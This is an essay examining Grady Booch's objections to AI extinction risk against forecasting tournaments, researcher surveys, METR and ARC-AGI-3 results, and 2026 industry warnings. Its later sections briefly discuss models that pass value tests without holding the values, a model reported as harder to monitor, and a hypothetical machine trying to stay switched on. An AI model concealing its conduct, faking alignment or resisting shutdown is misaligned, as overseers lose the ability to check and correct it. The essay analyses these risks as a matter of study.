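Booch would probably rank lower still by the forum essay's standard, which discounts AI researchers whose methods have achieved much less than deep learning, whichever side they take. Its examples are Judea Pearl, who is worried about the risk, and Melanie Mitchell, who isn't. This would presumably apply to Booch too, because of his hybrid design, Self. The standard is rather harsh, since someone can back the wrong method and still judge a danger well.

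### How well experts have predicted AI

Hinton's best-known failed forecast was about radiology. In 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train radiologists. Hinton has since said that he meant only the reading of scans, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

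Critics are right to bring up Hinton's forecast about radiologists. He knew that networks were getting good at recognising images, but he knew much less about the rest of a radiologist's work, such as advising other doctors, carrying out procedures and taking responsibility for a diagnosis. His mistake fits the objection because it concerned the part of the forecast outside his field. But it is a single case, and he and Bengio have also made the opposite error, by not expecting LLMs to gain their abilities so soon.

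The Forecasting Research Institute collected more systematic evidence in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts of 89 experts with those of 80 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

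Discussion hardly brought the experts and superforecasters closer together. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Someone who trusts general forecasting skill more than knowledge of a subject might take the lower figure as support for Booch. However, the forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

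Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more badly. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
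| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave these outcomes a 24.6% probability and the superforecasters 9.7%. This is some evidence that knowing the field helps people predict what AI will be able to do, but it is limited because all four results reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons.

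Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change. The rule did well because many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. Booch's argument from the history of AI works similarly. Such reasoning is often right, but it would have missed all four results in the table. It is also useless for predicting extinction, since it would predict survival every year, even the year extinction occurred.

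The institute had hoped to use participants' accuracy on short-term questions to judge whose long-term estimates to trust. But the correlations between that accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction, were all close to zero, so we can't use accuracy on those questions to decide which side to believe.

Superforecasters have at least responded to the surprise. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2028 from superforecasters and 2030 from experts, so the generalists expected faster progress on this question.

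### What AI researchers think

Hinton and Bengio are only two researchers, and one might prefer to survey the whole field. The best-known attempt is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. In 2023 she and her colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered. Different respondents saw slightly different versions of a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% on most versions and 10% on one.

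Estimates varied widely around the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, looked again at the 1,321 people who answered the most general version of the question. Their median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

Only about 15% of the people contacted took part, and worried researchers might have been more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace answers that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good reply to the charge of bias, but if people who have barely considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, the 5% may not reflect much expertise. Grace herself says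 the forecasts are rough and there is little reason to think them highly reliable.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents analyze the risk carefully. He is probably right. The survey still refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI takes extinction seriously, and Grace uses it partly for that purpose.

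A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and got what looks like the opposite result. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs, and another 4% named alignment and control. Grace has criticized the survey, partly for its response rate of only 4%. Even if the figures are right, the two sets of answers are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5% chance and worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The London result supports those who say that Hinton's priorities are unusual in his field, but it is little help in judging whether he has the probability wrong.

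Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This makes it harder to present the two laureates as eccentrics, though it doesn't mean that these researchers agree with Hinton about extinction, since they could want a slowdown because of jobs or cyberattacks.

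Agreement is weaker evidence when people have learned their opinions from one another. In an extreme example, Kauk put the question from Grace's survey to 241 LLMs. Their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks they were probably repeating what people had written, including published polls of experts, so their answers are far from independent judgements. Researchers can think for themselves, but they may also influence one another, since they read the same papers and know of Hinton.

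The forum essay ranked Hinton and Bengio below the people who build the latest systems. In July 2026, many of those people were among the 1,171 employees of leading AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. The signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement does not mention extinction, and most signatories are presumably no better trained in social forecasting than Hinton is. But they know the current systems first-hand, and they are asking for the means to slow down the work they are paid to do.

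## How Booch's objections stand after the progress of 2025 and 2026

In December 2024 Booch said that the AI industry was already seeing diminishing returns and that LLMs do not reason. Both claims are about what the technology can do, so later results can support or weaken them.

### Diminishing returns

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress with a measure it calls the time horizon. It gives models a large set of tasks that people have also attempted, and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27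 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has little room left to improve. But companies have also spent far more on AI, so Booch could still be right that each gain costs more than the last.

METR's time horizons are rough estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This uncertainty arises because some testers fail, some tasks have only a few attempts, and METR had to estimate the time for tasks nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the difference between one tester and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Booch's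 claim was about the trend, which depends on the more reliable figure, the doubling time. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

Models also seem to do much worse outside the test suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the doubling rate METR reports, real work would trail the benchmark by only a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. This is good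 evidence for a sceptic like Booch, though it suggests that AI is still improving at ordinary work, but more slowly.

A second METR study bears more directly on diminishing returns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at one leading company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent more. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

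Outsiders have to take this partly on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Even so, the finding weakens Booch's expectation that AGI would take "a few generations". He was judging what engineers could solve in a few decades, and past human progress is a poor guide if AI now does a good part of the engineering.

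### Reasoning

By February 2026 Booch had narrowed his view of what LLMs cannot do. In the Oxide and Friends podcast episode *Software Engineering Past, Present, and Future with Grady Booch* (2026), he granted that they can do induction and deduction but called them "architecturally incapable of abductive reasoning", meaning producing theories from data. He said an LLM trained on all the scientific literature up to the mid-1800s would never have discovered cells and viruses, because they were outside its training data. This was his reason for not worrying about superintelligence.

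The example does not work very well. Biologists had described cells long before 1850, so the training data would have included them. It would not have included viruses, but a human scientist with only the same books would not have discovered them either. Researchers discovered viruses through experiments, in which they filtered the sap of diseased plants and saw that it could still infect healthy ones. An AI agent can run experiments too if somebody gives it the means.

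The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to abduction. It puts an AI agent into abstract, turn-based puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal, so the agent has to work out both by exploring and then plan its moves. People can solve all the games, whereas leading models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on a setup that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. It also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, again only on the setup that preserved its reasoning.

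ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. This is a form of abduction, in which the model observes what happens, infers rules that could explain it and uses them to choose its next move. The theories are small, because the designers built the games from a few basic ideas that people already have. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the robustness of this ability the key question and suspected that open-ended tasks in the real world would cause many problems. But Booch had said that the architecture could not produce theories at all, and even small theories count against that. OpenAI has revealed little about how Astra works, so he might reply that it is no longer a plain LLM. His claim would then be true of an older kind of system but would give no reassurance about Astra.

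AI has also proved theorems that people could not. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1970s. The conjecture applies to any network of points joined by lines in which cutting a single line never splits a connected part in two. It says that one can choose a set of closed loops that together cover every line exactly twice. The training data contained no proof to copy, so the result is strong evidence against Booch's 2024 statement that the models do not reason. It doesn't contradict his later position, because a proof is deduction.

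His doubts have more support on tasks where the hard part is judging what is worth doing. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How much came from scale

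Booch predicted that scale alone would not be enough, and he has a good case on this point. OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which could solve famous problems in mathematics, did badly on ARC-AGI-3. The company's researchers then tripled the same model's score by turning on two settings, one that let it keep its earlier reasoning and one that condensed long histories so it could continue using them.

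Training methods have also changed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, credits this method with gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Davidson likewise thinks some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, rather than from extra research effort.

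The ARC Prize competition is another example. In 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won the contest on an older benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, with a score of 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. Faisal attributes the year's advances to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt while they work on a puzzle. The winning programs are open source and run offline, without using a leading company's largest model.

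Scale has probably still mattered a great deal, because reinforcement learning also uses computing power. But Booch was right that the field needed new ideas, though so far he has been wrong about how long they would take. Several came within two years, and engineers added them to LLMs instead of switching to a different architecture.

Marcus has a similar problem. He campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, and he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product now did so. Booch could claim the same vindication, since his own design, Self, also used symbols. But if symbols were one of the missing ingredients, being right about them is a reason to expect AGI sooner.

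### Sentience, bodies and goals

None of these results bears on whether a machine can be sentient, because a score measures what a system does, not whether it experiences anything. The results also do little to test Booch's view that human-like intelligence needs a body. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and the ARC games are two-dimensional puzzles with little of the noise and ambiguity that he says shaped human minds.

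The results also fall short of AGI by a demanding definition. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says its benchmarks measure the remaining gap. Marcus challenged a claim by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that Astra was AGI, arguing that success on the benchmark did not prove it. Booch's idea of a full synthetic mind is more demanding still, since it includes subjective experience.

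The bar for Hinton's and Bengio's warnings is much lower, because they require only a machine that pursues goals competently in unfamiliar situations, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 tests. Such a machine could try to stay switched on without feeling anything, as a chess program defends its king without caring about it. Sentience would matter more to how people ought to treat the machine, which was one of Booch's concerns in 2023.

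### Teaching machines human values

In 2017, Booch hoped that people would pass on their values to machines by training them. Marcus relayed an early, mildly encouraging report that Astra seemed more "alignable" than earlier systems, though he was not sure why. If the report is right, a more capable model can also be easier to teach, as Booch would have expected.

The same report said that Astra was less monitorable, meaning that people find it harder to track what the model is doing. This makes the improvement hard to confirm. A model that has adopted a value may behave identically in training to one that has only learned to pass the test for it. The difference appears only in situations that the training did not cover, where people need to see what the model is doing. So one model's apparent improvement is weak evidence that such lessons carry over reliably. The attack on Hugging Face showed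 that concealment is also a practical concern.

Recent progress also raises a difficulty that Booch did not discuss in 2017. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and nobody has an automatic check for mercy or justice. An AI legal assistant can practise finding the right precedent millions of times, with a reliable mark each time. Training the "sense of mercy" in Booch's example depends on human judgements, which are slow to collect and often conflict. Training may therefore improve a system's competence faster than its values. METR's finding about philosophical arguments also suggests this, although judging an argument badly is not the same as having bad values.

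In 2026 Booch talked more about the ethics of the people who build software. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that he could write software to track where someone is at every moment of the day, and that developers have to ask whether they should build such things. This concern applies even to software that learns nothing, but it does not address harm from a machine whose makers meant well.

### Booch's answer to Amodei

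In the same interview, on 4 February 2026, Booch called it "utter bullshit" that software engineering would be automatable within 12 months, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had claimed. The host had asked about the claim and took it seriously because Amodei had earlier predicted that AI would soon write about 90% of code, which the host thought had come true.

His main reason was that engineers do more than write code. They balance competing forces, including cost, law and users' needs. When a hospital replaces its patient records system, for example, someone has to decide how long the old one can be offline, which staff may see which records, and how much to spend on safety. In Booch's view, nothing Amodei and his colleagues describe deals with such decisions. Models designed useless evaluations for METR, which suggests that he has a point, since designing a good evaluation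 also means deciding what matters.

Booch also thought that AI tools mostly repeat familiar patterns. He uses Claude, and he told The Pragmatic Engineer that he had also asked Cursor to build an interactive diagram with a library he had never used, starting with five nodes and refining the result in plain English. He called this a breakthrough, but said it works only for things that people have done hundreds of times. The proof of the cycle double cover conjecture is a clear counterexample, at least in mathematics.

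He added that Amodei leads a company that needs to make money. That is a reason to check the forecast carefully, but it can't show that the forecast is wrong.

Booch expects AI to change software engineering about as much as compilers did. In the 1950s, some programmers feared that compilers, which translate code into instructions a machine can run, would destroy the profession, but people ended up writing much more software. The comparison may well be right about jobs, but it is misleading about risk. Unlike a compiler, which translates what the programmer wrote, an agent that receives a request in English has to decide how to fill in whatever the request leaves out. Bengio's example of the AI told to fix climate change is about this problem.

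Booch told Oxide and Friends that he treats an LLM like an energetic intern who needs guidance. For critical work, he keeps an "air gap" between the model and his production code, reading what it writes before he uses it. This is a sensible, modest form of human control, but it gets harder as tasks get longer, because someone has to understand what an agent produced on a task that would take a person 27 hours. Booch also accepted that other organisations would make different choices.

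### The alarm of September 2026

Booch told the same podcast that he worried about billionaires using AI to increase their power. He compared software to nuclear weapons because both change the balance of power, and he complained that "doomerism" gets a lot of press. He is not known to have commented on the alarm that came seven months later.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation. Zeteo reported that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that many people at leading AI companies publicly agreed. They included Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. One reader called Zeteo's article fear-mongering and asked how AI was supposed to kill anyone. The article mostly lists who was worried, so that was a fair complaint about it.

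Coxon told CNN that he was less afraid of what the models can do now than of AI that would "make itself more intelligent". Booch's doubts about present LLMs therefore do little to answer him, and METR's study of Anthropic two months later suggested that AI was already speeding up AI research. Coxon's complaint about the companies is close to Booch's worry about the powerful. Booch presents that worry as an alternative to fearing superintelligence, but the two are compatible, since Bengio argues that competition for power could lead people to give machines too much autonomy.

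Marcus shared most of Booch's doubts but had sided with Hinton in 2023. When the Daily Mail asked Marcus to comment on Hinton's departure from Google, he sent Hinton his comment and published Hinton's reply with his own remarks. Marcus and Hinton both wanted independent scientists to take part in decisions about AI.

Three years later, Marcus was more worried because he was less sure what Astra could do and what new risks it might bring. He was less sure because nobody outside OpenAI knew much about how the model worked, and he wrote, "I doubt the world is ready." An unreliable system is less likely to carry out a long plan against human interests but more likely to do something nobody intended.
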